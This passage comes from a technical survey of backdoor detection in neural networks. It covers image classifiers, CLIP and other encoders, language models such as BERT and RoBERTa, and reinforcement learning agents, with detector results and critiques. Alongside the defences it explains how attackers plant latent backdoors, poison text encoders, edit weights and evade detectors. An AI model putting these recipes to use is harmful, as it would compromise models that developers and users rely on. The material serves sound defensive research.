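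Comparing networks weight by weight works badly if they began training from random weights, because the order of the units within a layer is arbitrary. Suppose one network has a unit with incoming weights 0.9 and −0.2, followed by a unit with 0.1 and 0.4. Another network may have the same two units in the opposite order, and if the next layer's weights are swapped to match, it computes the same function. But the first weight is 0.9 in one network and 0.1 in the other, so comparing them is meaningless. A layer of ten units has about 3.6 million equivalent orderings.

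Huster and colleagues dealt with this by sorting the weights in each block. Both networks in the example then give −0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.9. Sorting discards the position of each weight but keeps every value, so the classifier can learn, for instance, that the tenth-largest weight in a block tends to be higher in backdoored models. The table gives their ROC-AUC with and without sorting for networks from a 2022 competition, which started from random weights, and networks from TrojAI, which started from a public model.

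| Task and architecture | Starting weights | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, small convolutional network | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs, vision transformer | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Street scenes, MobileNet | Pre-trained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Street scenes, ResNet | Pre-trained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
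| Street scenes, vision transformer | Pre-trained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Networks fine-tuned from the same model mostly keep their units in the same order, so sorting the units throws away useful information. Huster and colleagues describe the loss as slight, although it was nearly 0.2 for two of the three architectures here. An inspector therefore needs to know, or guess, how the supplier began training.

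To test whether the classifier was just learning to recognise particular triggers, they trained 400 networks on small pictures of clothing, using a checkerboard and a faint watermark as triggers. They fitted the classifier on clean models and models with one trigger, then tested it on models with the other. The ROC-AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00 with sorting, and between 0.45 and 0.63 without it. This is good evidence that different triggers can leave a common mark, at least when the same people train all the networks in the same way.

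The method generally needs about 50 example models per architecture, and it failed in a TrojAI round where the hidden models differed markedly from the examples. Networks with spare capacity may be harder to inspect. On a question-answering task, the method did worse on RoBERTa, a fairly large language model, than on two less complex models. This fits an earlier conjecture that a big network can learn a backdoor without much else in it changing.

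### Probing the later layers with artificial features

FreeEagle, Fu and colleagues' detector, needs no clean examples of the task. It assumes that the later layers of a backdoored network must prioritize the trigger's features over ordinary ones, which slightly raises the target's probability even when the trigger is absent. The difference may be as small as 0.01 versus 0.00001, and variation among real images hides it. FreeEagle therefore cuts the network at a hidden layer and generates its own inputs for the layers after the cut. In VGG-16, an image network, it cuts at the eighth layer.

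Call the part after the cut $g$. For each class $c$, the program searches for a feature vector $r_c$ that strongly suggests that class:

$$\min_{r_c}\ \ell\big(c, g(r_c)\big) + \lambda\,\|r_c\|.$$

The loss $\ell$ is the same as in trigger inversion, and the second term keeps the feature vector small. The program runs the search twice per class, averages the two results, passes the average through $g$ and records the probability of every other class. If the artificial features of many classes give an unusually high probability to, say, "frog", that class may be a target.

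To measure this, FreeEagle averages the probabilities that each class receives from all the others. With $v$ as the list of these averages, and $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ as the values a quarter and three-quarters of the way up the sorted list, the anomaly score is

$$M = \frac{\max(v)-Q_3}{Q_3-Q_1}.$$

$M$ was 0.96 in one clean CIFAR-10 model and 3.68 in a model whose backdoor turned birds into frogs, but only 0.40 in a model whose backdoor turned dogs into ships. Cats and dogs look alike, so "cat" already receives a fairly high average in clean models. A weak backdoor can add another fairly high class, which makes the highest one stand out less. FreeEagle therefore measures how far $M$ is from a typical clean value in either direction. With that value set at 1, the three models score 0.04, 2.68 and 0.60, so both backdoored models score well above the clean one.

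Fu and colleagues tested FreeEagle with thresholds that kept false positives to about 5%. It detected 97% to 99% of models with patch triggers that worked on every class, and 73% to 99% of those with blended triggers. When the trigger worked only on certain source classes, FreeEagle detected 70% to 89%, whereas Neural Cleanse never detected more than 33%, despite having clean images. FreeEagle uses each artificial feature vector to test one source class against all possible targets at once. For a traffic-sign model with 43 classes, it therefore needs 43 vectors, while a trigger search would have to try 1,806 pairs of classes one by one. FreeEagle did better on tasks with many classes, partly because an outlier is easier to recognise among 43 averages than among ten.

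Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, dropped the search for artificial features altogether. Their detector, HTell, feeds random vectors into the network's head, which is the last layer or last few layers. The reasoning is that a backdoor enlarges the region of feature space that the head assigns to the target, so random vectors should land in that region too often. For $N$ vectors, the basic measure for class $i$ is its average probability,

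$$r_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p_{n,i},$$

and HTell flags the model if the largest $r_i$ exceeds a threshold. In one test with ten classes, where equal shares would be 0.1, the threshold was 0.179.

For one architecture, HTell replaces the average with $\sqrt{\sum_n p_{n,i}^2}$, which gives extra weight to strong responses. Suppose one class gets a probability of 0.2 on each of 100 random vectors, while another gets 1 on 20 of them and 0 on the rest. Both average 0.2, but the new measure is 2 for the first class and about 4.5 for the second. This weighting helps if the backdoor responds only to features that point in certain directions.

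The random vectors also have to resemble the features the head normally receives. HTell passes 32 images of random noise through the network to check whether its features can be negative. If they can't, it usually draws numbers uniformly between 0 and 1, and otherwise it draws them from a bell curve centred on zero. Using the wrong distribution makes detection less accurate. On EfficientNet models, uniform draws caught 62.5% of the backdoors and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean models, while the bell curve caught 96.8% and flagged no clean models.

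DFBScanner, from an overlapping team, reads only the last layer's weights and biases and runs no inputs through the network. For each class it computes 12 basic quantities, such as the average weight, the spread of the weights, the bias, and how much the class's weights differ in direction from those of other classes. It then uses four measures of how unusual each class is on each quantity. With two further combinations, this gives 62 indicators. The developers select a subset of these for each architecture and task.

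DFBScanner averages the selected indicators to give each class an anomaly score, and then compares the list of scores $s$ with the average list from known clean models, $\bar{s}$, using the cosine similarity

$$\frac{s\cdot\bar{s}}{\|s\|\,\|\bar{s}\|}.$$

If the clean average for three classes is (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), a model scoring (0.3, 0.4, 0.9) has a similarity of about 0.87, while a model that matches the average exactly has a similarity of 1. The program flags the model if its similarity is below a threshold and names the highest-scoring class as the target. Comparing whole lists also works for backdoors that shift every class to the next one, which have no single target. DFBScanner flagged all 120 such models in its test. A variant of HTell that makes the same kind of comparison flagged 693 of 700 such models and wrongly flagged eight of 210 clean ones.

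### Results on large sets of models

HTell's developers trained more than 6,000 backdoored and more than 700 clean models, covering 14 architectures and 21 kinds of attack. On the main part of this collection, which has 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean models, HTell detected 99.03% of the backdoored models (missing 47) and wrongly flagged 2.11% of the clean ones (nine models). It took an average of 12.69 milliseconds per model.

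Yu and colleagues trained over 5,000 backdoored models to test DFBScanner. They highlight a true positive rate of 97.17% and a false positive rate of 0.95%, but these come from a smaller selection of 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models, on which the detector took about one millisecond per model. On 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, the true positive rate was almost the same, at 97.22%, but the false positive rate rose to 4.19%. The detector caught only 66% of the backdoors in a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Yu and colleagues suggest that the mark is spread over several final layers in such networks.

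The speed matters most to operators of model-sharing sites, who may have thousands of uploads to check. A developer with one downloaded model can wait ten minutes for a better answer. At HTell's false positive rate, a site with 10,000 clean models would have to investigate about 210 false alarms.

The HTell evaluation also tested earlier detectors on a selection of 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean models. These included FreeEagle, the average-weight test, and two data-free detectors, MM-BD and BARBIE. MM-BD measures how far an optimised input can push one class's score above the others, and BARBIE examines how the classes compete in the later layers.

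| Detector | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTell | 98.96% | 1.72% | 12 milliseconds |
| BARBIE | 87.85% | 59.05% | 102 minutes |
| Average-weight test | 57.78% | 15.51% | 0.2 milliseconds |
| MM-BD | 35.1% | 19.4% | 7 minutes |
| FreeEagle | 35.04% | 12.5% | 9 minutes |

FreeEagle's result is surprising because in tests by its developers, Fu and colleagues, it caught at least 70% of the backdoored models in every setting, with about a third as many false alarms. HTell's developers say they retuned each detector's threshold for every combination of task and architecture, so a badly chosen threshold is not an obvious explanation. However, the models in the HTell comparison were more varied. Its CIFAR-10 models covered seven architectures and ten kinds of attack, while Fu and colleagues mostly used one architecture per task and a handful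 of triggers.

One weakness of the comparison is that people testing their own detector have less reason to get the best results from its rivals. The HTell and DFBScanner papers also report identical figures for BARBIE, although their selections of models differ, so one paper probably copied the numbers from the other. Because the two papers share authors and use similar models, they don't independently confirm each other.

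### Calibration, pre-trained models and edited weights

HTell and DFBScanner are data-free in that a user needs no clean examples to inspect a model, but their developers needed data for each task to train the models used to choose the detectors' settings. HTell's developers trained 85 clean and 485 backdoored models, and DFBScanner's trained 160 clean and 864 backdoored models. DFBScanner also needs an average clean score for each class, which an inspector won't have for a model with an unusual set of classes, such as the employees of one company.

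A large collection of similar models can partly replace this calibration. Yu and colleagues added up to three backdoored models to each group of clean models with the same task and architecture, then used DFBScanner to look for outliers within the group. With three per group, it detected 51 of 54 backdoored models and wrongly flagged none of the 382 clean ones. A model-sharing site might have such groups, but a developer who downloads only one model wouldn't have them.

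Whether these results carry over to pre-trained models is much less certain. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models*, which the German security research centre CISPA lists among its papers at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, is the largest study of the question so far. It tested data-free detection on more than 30,000 models with common backdoor attacks and found that existing methods failed on most pre-trained models. The study improved the methods, but serious weaknesses remained.

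The researchers then turned to a new signal, convergence speed. In optimisation, the term normally means how quickly a search settles on an answer. They used it to trace the cause of the remaining failures and to build a detector that outperformed existing ones, though they still consider the problem unsolved.

This finding deserves more weight than HTell's 99% when a developer is inspecting a downloaded pre-trained model. The clean models in the HTell and DFBScanner experiments were trained from scratch, and the effect of sorting in Huster and colleagues' experiments shows how much a network's starting point can change what a detector must look for. However, when Yu and colleagues built classifiers on pre-trained encoders, HTell caught 119 of 120 backdoored ones and raised no false alarms on 60 clean ones. They had calibrated it, though, on classifiers built the same way, and it inspected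 the finished classifiers, not the encoders alone.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues found that the success of meta-classifiers and trigger inversion depended heavily on how intensively the attacker had trained the model on poisoned data. Both unusually aggressive and unusually cautious training made backdoors harder to detect. A meta-classifier whose examples all come from one standard training recipe may therefore learn features of that recipe as much as features common to backdoors.

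When attackers knew how the detector worked, HTell's detection rate fell as low as 5% and DFBScanner's as low as 2.5%. Probing one stage earlier in the network raised HTell's detection rate back to about 90% against the most damaging of these attacks, but the researchers did not test an attacker who expected that change.

An attacker may not need poisoned training. According to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*, a Microsoft researcher placed backdoors in a language model by editing very few of its weights, in work reported in November 2026. The explanation for the mark in the last layer depends on thousands of small training steps on triggered examples, which a direct edit doesn't involve. Detectors tuned to poisoned training may therefore miss these backdoors. However, HTell and DFBScanner both caught nearly all the backdoors that earlier editing attacks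 had put into image classifiers, where the edits still distorted the last layer's responses. For a language model with a few edited weights, comparing the file with the original is more dependable, provided the developer can get a trustworthy copy of the original.

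## Experiments on teacher models in transfer learning

Most of the networks in the experiments so far could already output the backdoor's target class. A latent backdoor, which Yao and colleagues described in 2019, instead targets a class that the teacher doesn't recognise but that a student may add later. Suppose a company plans to build a face recogniser for its offices from a teacher trained on celebrities. An attacker who wants to enter the building as a particular employee can plant a backdoor in the teacher that targets that employee. The backdoor starts to work when the company adds its staff as classes and trains the student.

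### How a latent backdoor avoids a class-by-class scan

An ordinary backdoor links the trigger to an output, but a latent backdoor links it to the features that the target produces in one of the network's inner layers. The attacker needs some pictures of the target and of other people, and works in four steps:

1. Give the teacher a temporary last layer that includes the target as a class, and train it on the new pictures.
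2. Choose an inner layer $k$ and compute a trigger for it. Yao and colleagues used a square covering 4% of the image, and adjusted its colours until other people's pictures had features at layer $k$ close to the target's.
3. Adjust the teacher's weights to bring these features closer still.
4. Put the original last layer back and publish the teacher, with advice on which layers to freeze.

In step 3, the attacker trains the network to minimise

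$$\ell\big(y, f(x)\big) + \lambda\, D\big(F_k(A(x)),\, \phi\big),$$

where $F_k$ gives the features at layer $k$, $\phi$ is the target's typical feature vector there, and $D$ is the average squared difference. The first term keeps the network accurate on ordinary pictures, and the second pulls triggered pictures towards the target. Computing the colours in step 2 is essential: with random patterns on traffic signs, the attack success rate stayed below 20%.

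If run on the published teacher, Neural Cleanse would search for a small trigger for every celebrity but never for the employee. In experiments on four pairs of tasks, the attackers had between three and 50 pictures of the target. The table also gives the average success rate with just one picture.

| Teacher's task | Student's task | Attack success rate | With one picture | Student's accuracy | Accuracy with a clean teacher |
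|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–4 | Digits 5–9 | 96.6% | 46.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| German traffic signs | US traffic signs | 100% | 70.1% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces | 65 other faces | 100% | 92.4% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Faces | Irises | 100% | 78.6% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

With the backdoored teacher, the face student lost nearly six points of accuracy, which a developer might notice if they had also built a student from a clean teacher. Accuracy rose slightly in the other three tasks.

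The attacker's pictures don't have to come from the same source as the student's training data. Phone photographs of American stop signs gave a 100% success rate, and irises cropped from web portraits gave 90.8%. The researchers also considered an attacker who wants to target the next US president before knowing who it will be. The success rate was 99.8% with one politician as the target, and still 60% with nine targets in the same teacher. An inspector who examined such a teacher before the election would have little reason to consider the eventual target.

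### Why the number of frozen layers matters

If the student keeps the teacher's first $k$ layers unchanged, a triggered picture and a real picture of the target produce almost the same input to layer $k+1$. The later layers will therefore give almost the same answer to both, no matter how the developer trains them. A student that has learned to recognise the target well will also reliably classify triggered pictures as the target.

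Training an earlier layer can break this link. In the face experiment, the attackers tied the backdoor to layer 14 of 16. The success rate was 100% when the developer trained only the last layer or the last two, but it fell to 0% when the developer also trained any layer before the 14th. Attackers therefore want to use as early a layer as possible. The earliest that worked well was layer 3 of 4 for digits, 6 of 8 for traffic signs, and 14 of 16 for faces and irises. Earlier layers have large outputs (about 25,000 numbers in the face network), and the search for suitable weights often failed. Yao and colleagues expect that an attacker with more data and computing power could make the attack work at earlier layers.

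They suggest that a developer carry out the attack on the downloaded teacher, find the earliest layer where it succeeds, and train from that layer onward. This needs no detector, but training more layers takes more data, and the student's accuracy fell as the number of trained layers grew. The 0% result also comes from an attack that relied on frozen layers. Some attacks on language models survive fine-tuning of the whole network, so fine-tuning isn't a general defense.

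A scan of the finished student model can at least search for the right class. When Yao and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on a backdoored student, the reconstructed trigger looked very different from the real one. They counted this as a failure, which is a harsh standard because detection doesn't require an exact copy of the trigger.

### Searching an encoder that has no classes

An encoder is harder to inspect because it has no classes. Developers often train image encoders by contrastive learning, which needs no labels and trains the network to give related inputs similar feature vectors and unrelated inputs different ones. In 2022 Jia, Liu and Gong presented BadEncoder, an attack on such networks. The attacker picks a reference picture, say of a truck, and trains the encoder to give every picture containing the trigger nearly the same feature vector as the truck. If a developer later builds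 a classifier on top of the encoder and includes a class for trucks, it will usually label pictures containing the trigger as trucks.

CLIP, a widely used model from OpenAI, pairs an image encoder with a text encoder. It can classify a picture without further training by comparing the picture's feature vector with those of captions such as "a photo of a ship" and choosing the closest caption. The attacker can therefore use either a caption or a picture as the reference.

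An inspector could build a classifier on the encoder and scan the classifier. Feng, Tao and colleagues tried this in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, using a backdoored encoder whose reference input was a picture of the digit 1 from a set of house numbers. In Neural Cleanse, a house-number classifier built on this encoder had an anomaly index of 2.18, just above the threshold of 2. Two other classifiers built on the same encoder fell below the threshold, with an index of 1.23 for one that recognized ten kinds of object and 1.49 for one that recognized traffic signs. The neuron-based scanner ABS also flagged only the house-number classifier.

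The two classifiers without the target class did not put all the triggered pictures in a single class, which a scan might have noticed. This answers a possible objection to Yao and colleagues' argument, namely that triggered pictures have such similar features that a classifier without the target would put them all in the nearest class. However, two classifiers on one encoder can't show that this never happens.

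Feng and colleagues' own detector, DECREE, looks for the crowding of feature vectors directly. They measured the cosine similarity between pairs of pictures' feature vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Adding the trigger to 1,024 pictures raised the average from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean encoder, but from 0.24 to 0.99 in a backdoored one. DECREE uses the same kind of mask and pattern as Neural Cleanse and searches for

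$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ |m| \quad \text{such that} \quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\cos\big(E(A(x_p)),\,E(A(x_q))\big) > 0.99,$$

where $E$ is the encoder and $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are a batch of different pictures. The formula contains no target class. It requires only that the trigger make all the pictures look nearly alike to the encoder. In a clean encoder, this normally takes a large patch that hides most of what distinguishes the pictures.

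DECREE divides the size of the reconstructed trigger by the largest size an input could have. It flags the encoder if the ratio is below 0.1, which roughly means that the trigger takes up less than a tenth of the picture. The threshold has to be fixed in advance because there are no other classes to compare with. The same threshold worked across three network sizes and several training sets.

The test used 111 clean and 333 backdoored encoders, some of them from CLIP. DECREE caught 330 of the backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged two clean ones. The three it missed all used captions as their reference, and Feng and colleagues suggest that using several captions spreads the triggered pictures over a wider region. A scan took 15 to 20 seconds because DECREE reconstructs only one trigger, however many classes a student might have. It also worked with pictures from a different dataset than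 the encoder's training set, which suppliers often keep private.

The test favoured DECREE because, for attacks with a reference picture, it included only encoders on which the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. In further tests, the detector could miss triggers spread over the whole picture and attacks designed to be stealthy. Feng and colleagues also trained one encoder to keep triggered pictures' feature vectors apart. Its ratio rose to 0.14, so DECREE missed it, while the attack success rate fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. They take the drop as a sign of robustness, but someone trying to get past a camera can often try twice and would probably accept a 70% success rate to avoid detection.

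### A backdoor between CLIP's encoders

DECREE assumes that the backdoor is in the encoder, but a company can adapt CLIP for a customer without changing either encoder. In one form of prompt tuning, the company trains only a small additional network, which takes each picture's feature vector and produces a few artificial words. CLIP puts these words before each class name in place of "a photo of a". A malicious company can train this network to respond to a faint change in the picture by producing artificial words that favour the target. The picture's features barely change, so an encoder scan would not find the backdoor.

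Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP-Inspector*, inspect the whole delivered classifier instead. Their tool takes 1,000 unlabelled pictures that belong to none of the classes. For each candidate class $c$, it searches for a change $\delta$ that it can add to all of these pictures:

$$\min_{\delta}\ -\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\Big[s_c(x+\delta) - \max_{j \neq c}\, s_j(x+\delta)\Big].$$

Here $s_c$ is the similarity between the picture and the text for class $c$, so the search tries to raise $s_c$ above the highest similarity for any other class. It may change each colour value by at most 4 of 255 levels, which is too little for people to notice. Neural Cleanse is badly suited to such triggers because it penalises the number of pixels covered, so it tends to change a few pixels drastically.

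Unrelated pictures are useful here because a clean classifier is unlikely to put them all in one class. In tests with an attack designed for prompt tuning, the reconstructed changes sent 91% of unrelated pictures to the true target, compared with about 5% for other classes. CLIP-Inspector gives a class a higher score for a higher success rate and a lower average loss during the search. It flags the model if any class scores at least two standard deviations above the average.

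The researchers built one clean and four backdoored models for each of ten datasets. CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of the 50 models correctly, with a ROC-AUC of 0.973, compared with 0.495 for an adapted Neural Cleanse and 0.687 for Pixel Backdoor, another trigger inversion method. The ROC-AUC is more informative than the accuracy because labeling every model backdoored would have been correct for 40 of them. CLIP-Inspector missed two backdoors and raised one false alarm, all on datasets whose classes CLIP separates poorly, such as aircraft models and textures.

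Ten clean models are too few to establish a false positive rate, and the threshold of two standard deviations looks low. If the scores of 50 classes followed a bell curve, at least one would exceed the threshold by chance in about two out of three clean models. The scores in the experiment evidently didn't follow that pattern, but a different set of classes might produce more false positives. Jindal and colleagues recommend setting the threshold using a few models known to be clean or backdoored, where possible. They also gave the tool a list of 50 candidate classes that always included the target. Scanning these took less than an hour on one high-end graphics processor, and scanning a model with 1,000 classes would take about 20 times as long.

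The developer can also use the reconstructed change to repair the model, by adding it to clean pictures, keeping their correct labels, and briefly training the small network on them. This lowered the average attack success rate from 84% to 6% and left accuracy at about 81%. Unlike detection, the repair needs labelled pictures from the customer's own task. It also worked on an attack that the researchers had designed to hinder the detector by making the backdoor respond only to the exact trigger, though this design had already reduced the attack's success rate to 64%.

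### Text encoders, and why fine-tuning can undo a check

Attackers can prepare pre-trained language models in a similar way. They choose some trigger words and a feature vector for each, and train the model to output that vector whenever the word appears. They don't know which class each vector will fall into once a developer has built a classifier, so they usually plant several very different vectors and later use a trigger that gives the answer they want. The attack takes little computation. In *LMSanitator*, Wei, Meng and colleagues (2023) planted such backdoors in the smaller version of RoBERTa in less than 25 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

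Tools that reconstruct words by searching over mixtures, such as PICCOLO, rarely found these triggers. LMSanitator searches for the planted output vectors instead. It inserts a few adjustable vectors into ordinary sentences after the model has converted the words into numbers, so it doesn't need to find real words. It then adjusts these vectors to move the model's output far from its usual value while making the outputs for different sentences as similar as possible. After finding one planted vector, it adds a penalty for finding the same one again. Single searches often fail (only about one in 20 succeeded in one larger model with one planted vector), so the program repeats them from many starting points.

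LMSanitator correctly classified 92.8% of a set of 960 models, half clean and half backdoored. In a separate test on 42 backdoored models, it found 239 of 252 planted vectors. It also found 11 of the 12 vectors planted in two models that the inventors of an earlier attack had published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

A developer who still wants to use a backdoored model can keep the list of planted vectors and compare the model's outputs with it during deployment. LMSanitator compares only the signs of the numbers and raises an alarm when more than 80% match. For a model with 768 output features, that means at least 615 matches, whereas an unrelated output would match in about 384. This works in prompt tuning because the language model stays frozen, so a trigger still produces the vector that the inspector found.

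Ordinary fine-tuning changes the model's weights and hence its outputs. A trigger may still lead to the attacker's class, but through a different vector from the one on the inspector's list. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls this the parameter shift problem and argues that inspectors should look for the trigger words, which stay the same however the weights change. Fine-tuning makes the list of vectors unreliable for monitoring the student, but if LMSanitator finds a backdoor in a downloaded model, later fine-tuning doesn't make that finding wrong. The problem is therefore narrower than the flaw in output-based detectors that *Patronus* describes.

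Patronus searches for eight trigger words at once. It favours words that move sentences far from their normal outputs, bring different sentences with the same word close together, and keep sentences with different trigger words apart. In a backdoored version of BERT, the average cosine similarity between a sentence's output with and without a trigger was 0.08, compared with 0.97 in a clean version. To choose a replacement $w$ for the current word $t$, the program estimates the change in its loss $L$ as

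$$(e_w - e_t)\cdot\nabla_{e_t} L,$$

where $e_w$ and $e_t$ are the vectors that stand for the two words inside the model. One gradient calculation thus gives an estimate for every word in the vocabulary, and the program tests the most promising ones properly. For triggers that the model splits into several tokens, it chooses from a list of 7,000 whole words so that it doesn't assemble meaningless fragments.

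Patronus found at least one trigger in 435 of 436 backdoored models. The test included no clean models, so it doesn't give a false positive rate. Finding every trigger was harder. For three versions of the attack, the next table shows the share of planted triggers found in 180 models, using each tool's most thorough setting.

| Trigger and attack | Patronus | LMSanitator |
|---|---|---|
| Single token, NeuBA | 100% | 90.5% |
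| Single token, POR-1 | 100% | 91.8% |
| Single token, POR-2 | 98.9% | 92.5% |
| Whole word, NeuBA | 86.3% | 75.8% |
| Whole word, POR-1 | 77.0% | 60.9% |
| Whole word, POR-2 | 83.6% | 70.2% |

These gaps matter for a filter that blocks known trigger words, because an attacker needs only one trigger that the inspector missed. Patronus therefore also repairs the model by training it to give the same output with or without a trigger, while keeping its outputs on clean text close to those of a frozen copy. Zhao and colleagues argue that this also disables missed triggers, because the triggers lead to a shared region of the feature space.

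The results after fine-tuning mostly support repairing the teacher model first. Without repair, a POR-2 backdoor in BERT succeeded 99.6% of the time on short film reviews, which is good evidence that such backdoors can survive fine-tuning. Repairing the teacher reduced this to 9.0%, close to the 8.0% of cases in which the trigger words changed a clean model's answer. On a test of offensive language, however, the rate fell from 100% to 45.6%, still well above the clean model's 30.9%. The backdoor's strength in the student also depended on the task, so inspecting the teacher can't predict how dangerous each student will be. A NeuBA backdoor in BERT succeeded 76% of the time on the short reviews but only 11% on a set of longer ones, compared with 9% for a clean model.

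AMDET, another defence, inspects the text encoders of CLIP and similar models. In *Assimilation Matters*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) noticed that a trigger makes the model's outputs for all the words in a sentence resemble one another. The words normally draw heavily on a marker at the start of the sentence, but when a trigger is present they draw on that instead, and it overwhelms their own meaning. AMDET searches for an artificial word that has this effect and also makes the output differ from that of an official or earlier version of the model.

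The search also found a natural backdoor in OpenAI's clean CLIP encoder, an artificial word that made an image generator draw nearly the same picture regardless of the rest of the prompt. To distinguish natural backdoors from planted ones, AMDET makes small changes to the artificial word and measures how the loss curves around the solution. The loss tends to rise smoothly in all directions around a planted backdoor and to change more irregularly around a natural one.

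On 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean models, AMDET caught 89% of the backdoors, and 92% of its alarms were correct. Its results varied widely between models. For one attack on CLIP, the reported figures imply about 40 false alarms among 300 clean models. For SigLIP, a similar model from Google, AMDET raised no false alarms but missed a fifth of the backdoors. AMDET also needs a trustworthy official version of the model for comparison, and it detected no backdoors when the researchers removed that comparison.

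### Tracing a student back to its teacher

People sometimes discover that a teacher model is dangerous only after developers have built student models from it. A service that uses one of these students may reveal nothing about the student's origin. *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2021) shows how to identify the teacher using only the student's most likely label for each query.

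For a candidate teacher with feature extractor $F$ and an ordinary picture $x$, the program starts from a plain grey image and looks for a second picture

$$x' = \arg\min_{\tilde{x}}\ \|F(\tilde{x}) - F(x)\|_2.$$

The two pictures can look completely different to a person, but the candidate teacher computes almost the same features for both. If the student uses that teacher's layers, it should usually give both pictures the same label. If it uses another teacher's layers, it is likely to process $x'$ as noise. The investigator sends the student many such pairs for each candidate and calculates the share with matching labels. The candidate with the highest share is the likely teacher. If even that share is below a set threshold, the investigator concludes that none of the candidates fits. The pairs for one teacher work on all of its students, so the investigator needs to compute them only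 once.

Chen and colleagues report high accuracy with few queries. The method also worked after developers had fine-tuned the teacher's layers, and when the starting pictures were unrelated to the student's task or were random noise. A high share of matches doesn't prove which teacher a student came from. For example, a student that gives most pictures the same label will match on most pairs whatever its teacher was.

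Fingerprinting also helps find backdoors only if the investigator already knows that a particular teacher has one. Even then, a backdoored copy of a public model produces nearly the same features as the original on ordinary pictures. Since the method tolerates light fine-tuning, it may well match students of both, and so identify the family of models but not the poisoned copy. An investigator who knows the trigger can check for the backdoor by testing the trigger on the student. As the paper's title suggests, attackers can also use fingerprinting, in their case to find services that have inherited a backdoor.

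### When the new training data may be poisoned too

A clean teacher doesn't guarantee a clean student, because the attacker may have altered the student's training data. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) consider a developer who doesn't know whether the attacker has poisoned the teacher encoder, the new data, or both with the same trigger. The developer also has no separate set of clean examples and only enough computing power to train the last few layers.

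Many earlier defences work badly under these conditions. In one test, Zhang and colleagues added pictures with triggers to a CIFAR-10 training set, where they made up 20% of the target class, and trained a new last layer on a frozen encoder. The attack success rate with a patch trigger was 92%. Five of six methods for removing poisoned pictures lowered it to between 59% and 87%, and the sixth removed none of the poisoned pictures. One of the six, activation clustering, caught 72% of the pictures with patches but none of those with a blended trigger. Such methods often look for examples whose features in the network are outliers. When the developer trains only the last layer, the encoder's features don't change, and the poisoned pictures don't stand out from the clean ones.

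Zhang and colleagues' framework, T-Core, looks for clean pictures instead of trying to find every poisoned one. It starts with a few pictures from each class whose relations to other pictures stay stable from layer to layer. To find more, it trains the model to forget these trusted pictures while continuing to learn from the rest. Clean pictures that resemble the trusted ones also become harder for the model to classify, so T-Core adds the pictures with the highest loss to the trusted set. A poisoned picture can keep a low loss because the model still responds to the trigger.

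T-Core then makes the model unlearn some of its training, retrains it on the trusted pictures, and uses the result to identify the encoder's clean channels, or groups of neurons. Finally, it trains the student with these pictures and channels, gradually adding more of the data.

The tests used five image datasets and covered five attacks on encoders and seven on training data. Zhang and colleagues report that none of 14 earlier defences was as effective as T-Core, either in the individual steps or overall. T-Core is useful for developers who have to build from parts they cannot fully trust, but it does not assess the supplier. It also depends heavily on the initial set of trusted pictures. If an attacker could get poisoned pictures into that set, the later steps would build on them.

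### Whether to inspect the teacher, the student or both

A developer who downloads a teacher model should inspect it before fine-tuning, with a method that doesn't need to know the target class. One inspection then covers every student built from that teacher, including students whose classes haven't been defined yet. For image encoders, DECREE is fast enough that there is little reason to skip it. A clean result deserves only moderate confidence, because DECREE misses some triggers and CISPA found that data-free detectors failed on most pre-trained models.

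The student needs its own inspection if someone else trained it, or if its training data came from a source the developer doesn't control. CLIP-Inspector's experiments show why a clean encoder isn't enough when someone else trained the student. A scan of the student can search for the backdoor's actual target only if that target is already one of the student's classes. A developer who later adds classes, such as new employees in a face recogniser, should therefore scan the student again, even if the teacher hasn't changed.

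Inspecting both makes most sense when the same supplier provided the teacher and the training data, since the same trigger could be in each and cleaning only one may leave the backdoor working. It is also worth the effort for a system that controls access to a building or steers a vehicle. When the teacher is no longer available, the developer can scan only the student. Fingerprinting is then useful if there is a list of known bad teachers to check against.

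## Experiments on reinforcement learning agents

Many policy networks output a score for each possible action, much as a classifier does for each class, so trigger inversion and weight analysis can run on them with little change. But an agent usually has several acceptable actions, and an attacker who wants it to fail needs it to keep choosing bad actions until it loses the game or drives into an obstacle. The trigger can also be spread over time, for example as a series of moves by an opponent, so that no single observation contains it.

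### How a backdoor makes an agent fail

In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) planted backdoors in agents that played six Atari games. The trigger was a three-by-three-pixel patch in the top left corner of the screen. For backdoors with a fixed target action, they altered as few as 20,000 of 80 million training observations, or 0.025%.

An agent learns from rewards, so the attacker has to make the target action look profitable. The training method judges an action $a$ in a situation $s$ by its advantage,

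$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

where $Q$ is the total reward the agent can expect after taking that action and $V$ is the average over the actions it might take. Suppose every action earned a reward of 1 whenever the patch was on the screen. Leaving later rewards aside, $Q$ and $V$ would both be 1, every advantage would be 0, and the agent would learn no preference. The researchers therefore forced the target action on half of the triggered observations, with a reward of 1, and other actions on the other half, with a reward of −1. That makes $V$ about 0 and the target's advantage about 1. A weaker attacker, who could change only observations and rewards, did about as much damage.

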